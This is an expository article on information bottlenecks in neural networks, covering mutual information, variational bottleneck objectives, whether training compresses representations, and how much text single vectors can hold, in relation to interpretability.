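# Information bottlenecks and the legibility of learned representations in AI systems

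## Bottlenecks, representations and what "legible" means

In machine learning, an information bottleneck is a limit on how much information a model can pass through an internal representation. A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, that list into another, and so on until it produces an output, such as the next word or the label of a picture. The lists in between are the network's representations of the input. They are usually long and numerous, and no engineer decided what each number should stand for. A bottleneck limits one of them to, for example, a single vector (a list of fixed length) or a few dozen bits, and the rest of the network gets all its information about the input through it.

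Part of the interest in bottlenecks comes from people who want to read what goes on inside models. A representation that holds less information may be easier for a person to read. Whether it is depends on what "reading" a representation means, and people use the term in several ways.

### One passage, one vector

One network, the encoder, can turn a passage of a few hundred words into a single vector of 2,048 numbers. Another network, the decoder, then reconstructs the passage from that vector. Training adjusts both networks until the reconstructed passages match the originals. The vector is a summary representation of the passage and the decoder's only source of information about it.

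*ReconSpan* (2026) describes such a system. An encoder turns each chunk of a document into a code, and a decoder uses the code to write the chunk back one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, starting from the end. The program then reverses the order of the tokens and joins the chunks. Masked autoencoders, which restore hidden parts of an input from an encoding of the visible parts, are closely related. A decoder can also produce something other than the encoder's input. In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) trained models whose decoder turns an encoded question about films into a database query.

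In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text one vector can hold. Instead of using an encoder, they used gradient descent to search, for each text, for a vector that makes a frozen language model produce that text when placed at the start of its input. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a single vector was enough for up to 1,568 tokens, at better than 99% accuracy when the model had the correct preceding tokens at each step. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes the same effect. This kind of search proves that such vectors exist, but not that an encoder would find them. Kuratov and colleagues put the best lossless compression by existing encoders at about ten tokens per vector.

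Most of the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token of its input and updates all of them layer by layer. In each layer, an attention step copies information between positions, and a small network then processes each position's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Some transformers, such as the widely used text encoder BERT, put a special [CLS] token that stands for no word in front of the input. People often treat its output vector as a summary of the whole input. Strictly, it is a summary representation only if the later part of the model receives that vector alone. In an ordinary transformer, later layers can still use the vectors at all the other positions.

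### Counting the information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A number drawn evenly from 1 to 8 has an entropy of 3 bits, since three yes/no questions are enough to find it. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which something else removes:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X\mid Z).$$

Suppose X is a number from 1 to 8, with each value equally likely, so that its uncertainty is 3 bits. If Z is the answer to "is the number above 4?", four candidates remain, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so Z carries 3 − 2 = 1 bit about X. *Back to Bits* (2025) points out that a comparison can never carry more than 1 bit, because it has only two outcomes. When Z is a representation that summarizes an input X, the information it carries about X, written I(X;Z), is called the rate, and some training objectives penalize it directly.

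In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) estimated how much information BERT's vector for an English word carries about its part of speech. The part of speech, with 16 possible tags, has an entropy of 3.61 bits in their data. With the best predictor they could train on BERT's vectors, 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained. The vector therefore carries about 3.38 bits of information about the tag, or somewhat more, since a better predictor might leave less uncertainty.

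The data processing inequality is the rule that later stages cannot regain lost information. If Y depends on X only by way of Z, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z).$$

Someone who has only the answer "above 4" has 1 bit of information about the number, and processing that answer with a network of any size cannot add more. In the running example, the encoder turns a passage into a vector and the decoder produces a restored passage from that vector, so the decoder cannot recover what the encoder leaves out.

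A language model can predict much of ordinary prose without the vector because it has learned the patterns of English, so token counts are a poor measure of how much information a vector holds. Kuratov and colleagues found that a vector for Llama-3.1-8B held 1,568 tokens of a novel but only 792 tokens of randomly drawn words. Yet it removed nearly the same amount of uncertainty in both cases, about 4,900 and 4,500 bits. They also calculate that a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each could in principle store 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Their 1-billion-parameter Llama model has input vectors of that size, but on novels these removed only about 2,100 bits of uncertainty, some 6% of the theoretical limit. A vector may therefore have enough theoretical capacity for a page of text and still tightly restrict what can be stored in practice.

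### Information that nobody can read

Let S be a sentence and T some grammatical fact about it. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so by the data processing inequality they cannot contain more information about T than the sentence does: I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)). If different sentences always give different vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so the inequality also holds in reverse and the two quantities are equal. BERT then adds no information about T to the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field lacked a proper account of a different property, which they called ease of extraction.

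Encryption makes the same point more bluntly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider a text encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher, under a public key. With unlimited computation anyone can get from the ciphertext to the plain text, so both have the same mutual information with whatever one wants to predict, the topic for instance. To any person or realistic program the ciphertext is useless. Their remedy is to fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers and to count only what those readers can get:

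$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise about Y that any reader in the set achieves when it has X. If the set contains every possible function, this is mutual information again.

As a toy example, let t be 1 if a verb is in the past tense and 0 if not, with each equally likely. Store a random bit k and a second bit that is 1 exactly when t and k differ. Either number alone carries no information about tense, but together they carry all of it, 1 bit. If only logistic regressions can be used to predict tense, the usable information is 0 bits, because they can only weigh the two numbers and add them up. Decoding t from the two numbers first would raise it to 1 bit. Computation can therefore increase usable information, though it can never increase mutual information, and the purpose of a good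 encoder can fairly be described as making this increase. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) similarly notes that learned representations cannot have more Shannon information about a label than the input has, but can have more usable information.

The internal vectors of large language models are harder to read than plain text but easier to read than ciphertext. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for almost all parameter settings of a standard left-to-right transformer, different prompts produce different vectors at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. In principle, that one vector therefore identifies the entire prompt, although the theorem assumes exact real numbers and coarse rounding can produce collisions. Their recovery algorithm,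 however, needs the vectors at every position. It tries vocabulary entries until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the next. They left efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the premise that a single correct answer exists but is hard to compute.

### Four senses of "legible"

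Calling a representation legible can mean any of four things.

- Recoverable: a simple reader can extract the fact from the representation.
- Separated: one component carries one factor and nothing else.
- Nameable: a person can say correctly what the component stands for.
- Used: changing the component changes the model's output in the way its reading predicts.

A representation can preserve information without separating it into individual components. Suppose an encoder stores two facts about a sentence, its tense t (0 for present, 1 for past) and the number of its subject n (0 for singular, 1 for plural), as their sum, a = t + n, and their difference, b = t − n. Both facts are recoverable, since t = (a + b)/2 and n = (a − b)/2. But neither component represents one fact alone. For example, a = 1 may mean a singular subject in the past or a plural one in the present. Someone examining the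 components one at a time would see two features that each mix tense and number, even though the representation has lost neither fact.

Conklin and Smith measured a looser version of this gap in trained transformers. On the task with questions about films, their medium-sized model had an information score of 0.953 at the end of training, where 1 means vectors spread evenly over the available range. Its score for keeping different words in different regions of the space was 0.196 out of 1. They acknowledge that their information score is rough, and it tracks clustering more than true entropy. Still, a high score on one measure clearly does not imply a high score on the other.

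A component that is separate from the others may still be hard to name. It might follow exactly one regularity of the training text for which no language has a word. A named component can also carry information that its name doesn't cover. In a concept bottleneck, a layer whose components engineers train to stand for named concepts, the component for "has wings" could settle at 0.81 for gulls and 0.84 for terns. The name would be correct, but the next layer could use the second decimal to distinguish the species. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) identifies this kind of leakage as a main obstacle to interpreting such models, because a concept layer doesn't guarantee that only the intended concept gets through.

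Probably the most common mistake in interpreting representations is to assume that a model uses whatever information can be recovered from them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe, a small model that predicts a property from a frozen representation, to tell past from present in new sentences. For one of their encoders, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, against 82.9% when the encoder's training data had mixed tenses; guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information evidently came from the pretrained word vectors, since the probe's accuracy fell to 61% when the encoder started from random ones. These were recurrent networks of a kind now little used, but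 the argument does not depend on the architecture, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the same warning about transformers.

Newer models behave similarly. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether some object was present. Simple probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scene, though the target's position was harder to recover. Most of this information was unnecessary for the answer, including the colours and materials of background objects that the question did not ask about.

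In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, 400 patient cases, of which 144 were hazardous. The model's answers flagged 65 of the hazardous cases, or 45%. A linear probe on the model's internal vectors ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and found 3,695 features associated with hazard. When they intervened by holding the top 20 at levels typical of correctly flagged cases, none of the model's answers changed.

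Some of this gap is an artefact. The two percentages are on different scales, and the probe had learned from physicians' labels what counts as a hazard, while the model had only a prompt. The autoencoder was also weak, because it was trained on only these 400 cases and about 1,455 of its features were active on each token, which is not very sparse. Fixing random features also had no effect, so this kind of intervention may simply not influence the model. The result is a fair example of features with a plausible label and no demonstrated use, but it is weak evidence that the model did not use the information.

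Some philosophers would include use in the definition of a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) counts an internal state as representing something only if the state carries information about it that the system itself can use. Engineers mostly call any internal vector a representation, then use experiments to find out what information it carries and whether the system uses it.

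### The hope and the worry

The argument for bottlenecks as an aid to reading is that a representation that carries less information leaves less to interpret. A one-bit representation has two states, and a person can go through the inputs that lead to each. Doing the same for the 1,024 states of a 10-bit representation is tedious but possible. And if training keeps only what the task needs, what remains should be what matters. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this to named concepts, limiting how much information about the input can reach them to keep out redundant and spurious detail. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) puts the bottlenecks on the attention pathways of an image model, so that researchers can tally the information transmitted, patch by patch, and see which communication the model's predictions depend on. The vision-language experiment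 also offers some support. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the model's two highest output scores, for "yes" and "no", mainly held information about what could alter the answer, such as noise in the image. Details the question didn't ask about reappeared as they included more of the scores.

The worry is based on the redundancy of ordinary language, which is part of what makes it readable. Good compression removes whatever is predictable, and a perfectly compressed text is indistinguishable from random bits. Arithmetic coding, a near-optimal compression method, is an example. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each letter, multiplies the interval's width by the probability that a language model gives that letter after the preceding text. The output is the binary expansion of a number inside the final interval. A run of bits such as 10111001 therefore has no fixed meaning,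 because what it stands for depends on everything before it.

*Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) reports that a transformer trained on a stream of compressed text predicted at chance. This held even when the compressor used only the frequencies of single characters, so the obstacle was the coding itself. When the researchers restarted the compressor every 16 bits, so that each 16-bit token covered its own stretch of text, the model learned and beat models trained on raw bytes. It still did worse than models trained on ordinary tokens, which the researchers attributed partly to the unstable match between tokens and words. Because the experiment tested how well networks could learn from a lossless bitstream, it is only indirect evidence about how well a person could interpret a learned vector.

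That code was lossless, so the trouble came only from packing information tightly, whereas the hope for bottlenecks depends on discarding it. An encoder with a limited vector size can discard details or pack the ones it keeps more tightly. A limit on mutual information can be met only by discarding information, because reversibly scrambling a representation leaves I(X;Z) unchanged. For the same reason, the limit doesn't favour a readable form for the information that remains.

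## The training objective that trades compression against prediction

A limit on the rate forces an encoder to discard some information but doesn't determine which. Engineers who compress sound or pictures usually decide what to discard using a distortion function, which scores every possible error. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) argued in *The information bottleneck method* that nobody knows the right function for a signal such as speech, because it depends on which parts of the sound a listener's brain uses. They proposed instead choosing a second variable Y and treating information in the signal X as relevant if it helps to predict Y. For a speech recording, the words are relevant if Y is the transcript, while the sound of the voice is relevant if Y is the speaker's identity.

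The encoder is then a rule p(z|x) for turning inputs into codes, and the rule may involve chance. The best rule minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The first term is the rate. The second is the information that Z carries about Y, multiplied by a weight β, so an extra bit about Y improves the objective only if it adds fewer than β bits to the rate. At β = 0, the best encoder gives every input the same code. As β grows, the best code becomes more detailed.

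The encoder computes Z from X without access to Y, so by the data processing inequality, each bit of information Z carries about Y requires at least one bit of rate. No code therefore does better than an empty one when β is 1 or less, as Park, Fahs and Assaad (2026) point out in *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables*.

### Encoding two coin flips

Let X be two fair coin flips, A and B, and let Y be a copy of A that is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who knows A still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Y, so I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Four possible codes compare as follows.

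| Code Z | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective | Objective at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (both flips) | 2 | 0.531 | 2 − 0.531β | 0.41 |
| A | 1 | 0.531 | 1 − 0.531β | −0.59 |
| A XOR B (1 if the flips differ) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sending both flips is never the best choice, because B adds one bit without helping to predict Y. A XOR B takes as many bits as A but is useless for predicting Y, since B is fair and the XOR therefore carries no information about A. That leaves A and the constant. Sending A is better when 1 − 0.531β is below zero, which means β above about 1.88.

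An encoder can start sending a noisy copy of A before that. Suppose Z is A flipped with probability q. Its rate is 1 − h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Z and Y disagree with probability 0.1 + 0.8q, so Z carries 1 − h(0.1 + 0.8q) bits about Y. When q is close to one half, both amounts are tiny, but the second is 0.64 times the first. A noisy copy can therefore beat sending nothing as soon as β exceeds 1/0.64, about 1.56. At β = 1.7, the best encoder flips A about 16% of the time. It uses 0.37 bits of rate to get 0.23 bits about Y, for a score of −0.018, whereas an exact copy would score +0.10.

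In *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, Tavakoli and Bose (2026) analyse an example with the same arithmetic and prove that above the threshold the best code is somewhat noisy, however large β becomes. But the noise shrinks quickly, and at β = 2 the best encoder flips A only about 5% of the time.

Tishby and colleagues also gave the general form of the solution. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D[p‖q], the average extra surprise from expecting q when the truth is p, which is never negative and is zero only if p and q agree. The best encoder satisfies

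$$p(z\mid x) = \frac{p(z)}{N(x,\beta)}\exp\big(-\beta\, D[\,p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid z)\,]\big),$$

where N makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each input goes mostly to codes that make a similar prediction about Y. The input enters the divergence only through p(y|x), so two inputs with the same prediction get exactly the same distribution of codes. In the coin example, that is how B disappears without anyone having to mark it as irrelevant.

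The equation is circular, because p(y|z) depends on the encoder. Tishby and colleagues solve it by starting from a guess and recomputing the distributions in turn until they converge. This requires a table of probabilities over all possible inputs, which is feasible for a list of words but not for photographs or passages of text.

An exact solution also exists when X and Y are jointly Gaussian. The best encoder then measures X along a fixed set of directions and adds noise. Tavakoli and Bose stress that β changes only the gain on each direction, not the directions themselves. A direction whose correlation with Y is ρ has zero gain until β passes 1/ρ². (A and Y in the coin example have a correlation of 0.8, and 1/0.8² is again 1.56.) Raising β therefore adds directions one at a time, starting with the most predictive, so an interpretation of a direction at one value of β would still hold at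 another, which is not guaranteed for neural networks.

### A version that neural networks can minimize

In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) made the objective trainable by replacing both mutual information terms with bounds that a network can compute. They put the weight β on the rate, so a large β means strong compression, the opposite of the original convention. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) keeps β on the prediction term. To avoid confusion, the weight on the rate can be written as λ = 1/β, where β is the weight on prediction.

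The derivation begins with a noisy encoder. For an input x, a network outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the code is

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon,$$

with ε drawn afresh from a standard normal distribution. Without noise the rate would generally be infinite, because a real number has endless digits in which to store things. And since ε comes from outside the network, z is an ordinary differentiable function of μ and σ, so gradient descent works as usual.

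Next comes the prediction term, I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). Computing it exactly requires the true probabilities p(y|z), which nobody has. A decoder network q(y|z) stands in for them. Its average surprise is the true uncertainty H(Y|Z) plus an average KL divergence between the true probabilities and its own, and that divergence cannot be negative. Hence

$$I(Z;Y) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y\mid Z)].$$

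The entropy H(Y) is fixed by the data, so reducing the usual prediction loss raises a lower bound on the information the code carries about Y. A poor decoder can make the code look less informative than it is, but not more.

The rate is the average divergence of p(z|x), the codes for one input, from p(z), the codes for all inputs together. Computing p(z) would require averaging over every input, so a fixed distribution r(z), usually a standard normal, takes its place:

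$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D[\,p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\,] \;=\; I(X;Z) + D[\,p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\,] \;\ge\; I(X;Z).$$

The substitute is never smaller than the rate, so someone inspecting the code can tell from an average penalty of 5 bits that the code carries at most 5 bits about the input.

Putting the two together gives the loss of the variational information bottleneck:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y\mid Z)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\, D[\,p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\,].$$

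If r is standard normal, the penalty for one number of the code is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, the penalty is zero and the number carries no information about the input. For an input with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits.

Alemi and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a code of 256 numbers. The error rate was 1.13%, against 1.38% for an ordinary network, and the models also better resisted inputs designed to mislead them. The best results came at a measured rate on the order of 10 to 100 bits. Naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits, so the best classifier's code may well have kept much about the handwriting that the label did not require, though this is uncertain because the measured rate is an upper bound. The setting that predicts best therefore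 does not necessarily leave a reader the least to interpret.

If the decoder's task is to reconstruct the input, so that Y = X, and λ is 1, the objective becomes the loss of the variational autoencoder. Alemi and colleagues describe that model as a special case of an unsupervised version of their method. In the running example, the encoder would add noise to the passage's vector, and the loss would include a penalty for every bit the vector carried.

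At λ = 1, the two bounds imply that this loss is at least H(X|Z) + I(X;Z), which equals H(X) whatever the rate. A decoder strong enough to model passages without help can reach this minimum with a vector that carries no information. Language models are close enough to this strength that the problem is a practical concern for text. Putting information into the vector reduces the loss only if the decoder models passages imperfectly without it.

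### When the code ends up empty

Researchers call it collapse when the encoder produces the same distribution of codes for every input. The penalty is then zero, and the decoder can do no better than guess from overall frequencies. Collapse is sometimes optimal, as in the coin example at any β below 1.56. It can also happen because the decoder does not need the code, or because training settles on an uninformative code when a better one exists.

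On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues found that the error rose sharply once λ passed roughly 0.01, where the rate fell below the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. They also trained a version with a two-number code, so they could plot each image as an ellipse covering its likely codes. As λ rose, the ellipses grew and those for different digits began to overlap. Past a critical value of λ, the code lost almost all information about the digit.

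Tavakoli and Bose compared two ways of reaching a given rate. In end-to-end training, one network per value of λ learns to extract features and compress them at the same time. In the alternative, they first train a network to classify images with no rate penalty and freeze it. They then train a small compressor and decoder on its output, separately for each λ. They prove that if the frozen output keeps all the information the input contains about Y and the compressor is flexible enough, this separation loses nothing at any λ.

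They ran both on four image collections (MNIST, the house numbers of SVHN, and the object photographs of CIFAR-10 and STL-10), with eight values of λ and ten random seeds. When each collection had its own models, accuracy averaged over the values of λ was 65.6% for the frozen approach and 57.3% for end-to-end training. With all four collections pooled, the figures were 67.1% and 57.1%. Before averaging over λ, the pooled results show a large difference between weak and strong compression. Each cell gives the frozen approach first and end-to-end training second. The total loss is the reported prediction loss plus λ times the reported rate.

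| λ | Accuracy | Rate (nats) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 71.1% / 68.5% | 11.6 / 19.1 | 1.06 / 1.04 |
| 0.134 | 68.1% / 60.7% | 3.2 / 3.3 | 1.59 / 1.66 |
| 0.259 | 64.2% / 43.6% | 2.5 / 1.7 | 1.90 / 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 53.1% / 14.8% | 1.5 / 0.0 | 2.26 / 2.29 |

At λ = 0.5, the end-to-end networks had collapsed to an empty code, while the frozen approach was still right more than half the time. Training minimizes total loss, however, and the two total losses are almost equal, so the collapse reflects the weight λ puts on compression more than a failure of training. At λ = 0.259, the gap in loss is larger, and end-to-end training does seem to have missed a better code. The extent of the collapse at this value also varied considerably with the random seed.

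At weak compression, end-to-end training had the lower prediction loss and its stated probabilities were more reliable. The paper's abstract reverses this result, but the tables are clear. When Tavakoli and Bose compared the methods at equal measured rates instead of equal λ, the end-to-end networks predicted better above about 3 nats among models trained on a single collection. The frozen approach's advantage in accuracy therefore comes mainly from still sending useful information at every λ. A single end-to-end network that received λ as an extra input did better than the separate ones, at 60.9% for single collections, but it still did not match the frozen approach.

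The compressor's only information about the image was the frozen network's ten class probabilities, which were already readable. The experiment therefore does not show how well separation would work with a frozen representation that holds many kinds of information, such as the vector for a passage of text.

### Whether ordinary training compresses by itself

Most networks are trained without a rate penalty. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that ordinary training compresses a network's representations anyway. In a first phase, a layer's information about the label, I(Z;Y), would rise. In a second, longer phase, its information about the input, I(X;Z), would fall as the network discarded irrelevant detail. They expected the second phase to explain why networks work on new data. If this were generally true, trained networks would already have something like a bottleneck.

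In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small fully connected networks. To estimate the information, they sorted each unit's activation into bins. A layer of 16 units then becomes a string of 16 symbols, and counting how often each string occurs gives a probability distribution, from which the entropy can be calculated (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, *Learning is Forgetting*, 2026).

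Saxe and colleagues objected that the second phase depended on the activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output. They found no compression with ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, according to *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026).

The choice of activation function can affect whether a network appears to compress its input. Suppose a unit receives 0.5 for one input and 1.5 for another, multiplies each by a weight and applies tanh, which flattens out at 1. With a weight of 1, the outputs are 0.46 and 0.91, which fall into different bins of width 0.1. If training raises the weight to 10, both outputs are above 0.999 and share a bin, so the estimate of I(X;Z) drops. The outputs still differ, however, so the network has not erased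 the distinction. A ReLU unit with the same weight would give 5 and 15, with no apparent compression.

Later results were mixed. According to Spiridonov and colleagues, Gabrié and colleagues did find compression with ReLU on tasks that mixed relevant and irrelevant information, and a review by Geiger concluded that the choice of estimator strongly affects the outcome. Conklin and colleagues report that Goldfeld and colleagues found a network did not need compression to do well on new data.

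These disagreements stem from a problem with I(X;Z) itself. An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. If inputs and activations are continuous, I(X;Z) is generally infinite. If there are finitely many inputs and each gives a different activation vector, I(X;Z) equals H(X) before, during and after training. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, therefore calls the bottleneck quantities degenerate for deterministic models. Language models have the same problem. Their last vector in principle almost always identifies the prompt, so an exact measurement would find no compression at any stage of training.

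One reply is to add noise to the activations. Mutual information is then finite, and two inputs count as distinct only if their activations differ by more than the noise. With noise of size 0.1, the tanh unit in the calculation above actually loses the distinction between its two inputs. Another reply is to leave the network unchanged, state the estimator, and treat its result as information at the estimator's resolution. Both are legitimate, but they make "the network compresses" a claim about how tightly the network clusters its activations on a scale the researcher has chosen.

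That may be the more useful statement for legibility, since no reader has infinite precision. Spiridonov and colleagues go further and replace mutual information with a measure of what a simple decoder can recover. They took nine image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct each layer's input from its output. In seven of the nine, the share of the variance that the decoder recovered fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. How severely a layer narrows its input predicted the loss more consistently than its depth did. Compared with random weights, training did not consistently increase or reduce the loss across architectures. On this evidence, much of the loss comes from the shape of the network.

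### Compression in large language models

Conklin and colleagues studied the question in large language models. Sorting every activation into bins would take far too much memory in models of that size, so they used an estimator that depends only on the direction of each vector. It scales each vector to length 1 and assigns it partly to each of 100 random points on the unit sphere, with more weight on the points closest to it in angle. Averaging these assignments over all tokens in a sample of text gives a distribution over the 100 points. The entropy of that distribution, divided by its maximum possible value and averaged over the layers, gives a score from 0 to 1. A high score means the vectors point in many directions.

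To find the mutual information between the vectors and the current token, the researchers computed the score for all vectors together, then subtracted the average of the scores for each token's vectors. For I(X;Z) the label should be the entire preceding text, and for I(Z;Y) the entire text that follows. Almost no long context occurs twice, so they used windows of one to four tokens on each side. The text was 10,000 samples from C4, a large crawl of web pages.

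The main subject was OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the two phases appeared much as Tishby and Zaslavsky had predicted. Information about the following text rose first. Then, about when the prediction loss started to level off, information about the preceding text began a slow decline that lasted for most of training. The pattern also held on two other bodies of text and with 50 reference points instead of 100. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved the same way.

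The 1-billion-parameter model went through only the first phase, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from good compression. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress a given amount of data, and results from other families fit this loosely. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, also failed to compress well. But size alone does not determine whether a model compresses well. In the older Pythia family, trained on far less text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did compress, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training.

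They then compared 47 finished models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The correlations, with information measured at the level of single tokens, were:

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark average |
|---|---|
| I(X;Z), information about the preceding text | −0.38 |
| I(Z;Y), information about the following text | 0.08 (not significant) |
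| The ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |

Better models thus tend to keep less information about the current token for each bit they hold about what follows. A larger share of their information is also about the combination of a token with its neighbours. The ratio did not predict instruction following, but the preference measure did. That measure is hard to interpret because the preferred answers in the data were often more correct, and a stronger model would presumably tell them from the others anyway. Models of one family also share data and methods, so the 47 models provide fewer than 47 independent observations.

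Conklin and colleagues conclude that language models learn an "optimal compression" of their training data. "Optimal" here means a ratio near 1, but even the best encoder can't always reach 1. In the coin example, Y is noisy, so no code can get more than 0.64 bits about Y per bit of rate. The researchers acknowledge that their line is generally looser than the true frontier, which they could not compute at this scale. With short windows the line is not even a strict bound, because a vector computed from the whole context can hold information about the next token that the current token does not supply, and the data processing inequality doesn't rule that out. They also don't claim to have measured the true entropy of the vectors, only a quantity suited to comparing models on the same text. The decline during training looks like a real and fairly robust regularity in how the vectors are arranged,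 but how close it comes to an optimum is much less certain.

None of this makes the models more legible. A falling score for I(X;Z) means that vectors for different tokens have become harder to tell apart by their rough direction. The score does not show what information was lost or what the remaining directions mean. The estimator cannot assign meanings to directions because its reference points are random, so rotating all the vectors together leaves the expected score unchanged. A model that stored tense and number on two separate axes would get the same expected score as one that stored their sum and difference. Conklin and colleagues did not aim to make such distinctions, since they argue for interpreting a model as a whole instead of through its individual parts.

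## Limits built into the architecture: narrow vectors, summary tokens, discrete codes and sparse layers

A rate penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the number of bits a representation carries, and training determines that number. Engineers can also limit a representation through its architecture, with no extra loss term, by using a short vector, a few summary positions, a fixed list of codes, or a rule that only a few components may be active at once. The amount of information these limits let through varies by orders of magnitude, and some barely restrict it.

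The base version of BERT produces vectors of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one vector holds 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits. Identifying one entry in BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 words and word pieces takes log₂ 30,522 ≈ 14.9 bits, so the vector could nominally hold about 825 entries, in any order. A code chosen from a set of 1,024 carries 10 bits, which is too few to identify one entry.

A vector can hold even more text when the text is ordinary prose, because the decoder can predict much of it. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, fitted single vectors to passages from old books. To make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a passage exactly, a vector had to remove about 3 bits of uncertainty per token. At that rate, 12,288 bits would cover about 4,000 tokens. Encoding a few hundred words of prose in one BERT-sized vector therefore doesn't by itself force the encoder to leave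 anything out.

### What fits through one vector

The width of a vector is a poor guide to how much it holds in practice. Pythia-1.4B, OPT-1.3B, OLMo-1B and Llama-3.2-1B all take input vectors of 2,048 numbers. When Kuratov and colleagues compressed passages from books into one such vector, the longest passage that could be recovered with 99% accuracy was 160 tokens for Pythia, 128 for OPT, 384 for OLMo and 512 for Llama. Each model had a fairly constant capacity in bits. A text could be recovered intact if its total uncertainty was below that capacity. If it was above, the vector reduced the uncertainty by roughly the capacity. Adding vectors raised the capacity almost in proportion, up to 7,168 tokens in 16 vectors with Llama-3.2-1B.

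The 99% threshold is measured with the model given the correct preceding tokens at every step. When the model generates freely, it has to continue from its own mistakes, so one early error can spoil the rest of the text. Tarasov and colleagues found that the errors came at the start, where they do the most damage. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, a vector at 99.1% accuracy missed the first two tokens every time, and free generation matched 0.4% of the text. In another, with 1,568 tokens and 99.96% accuracy, free generation matched 40% on average. The standard deviation was 49 percentage points, close to the maximum possible with an average of 40%, so nearly every text must have been reproduced either whole or hardly at all.

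Their own procedure starts with a vector for the first token alone, then adds one token at a time, restarting the search from the previous vector. It stops when a fixed number of steps no longer yields perfect reproduction. With this procedure, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, with no errors in free generation. The original claim about capacity therefore largely holds, though the figure is modestly lower.

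This capacity depends heavily on the frozen decoder. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, down to its first few layers and repaired each cut with a little extra training. One vector of unchanged width held 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with the complete model. They conclude that capacity rises with both the depth and the size of the decoder. Their smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, doesn't fit that rule. Its vector held 455 tokens with eight layers but only 335 with all 24, and with two layers it held more than the two-layer Qwen3-8B. The cut versions had received extra training and the complete models had not, which may explain part of the mismatch.

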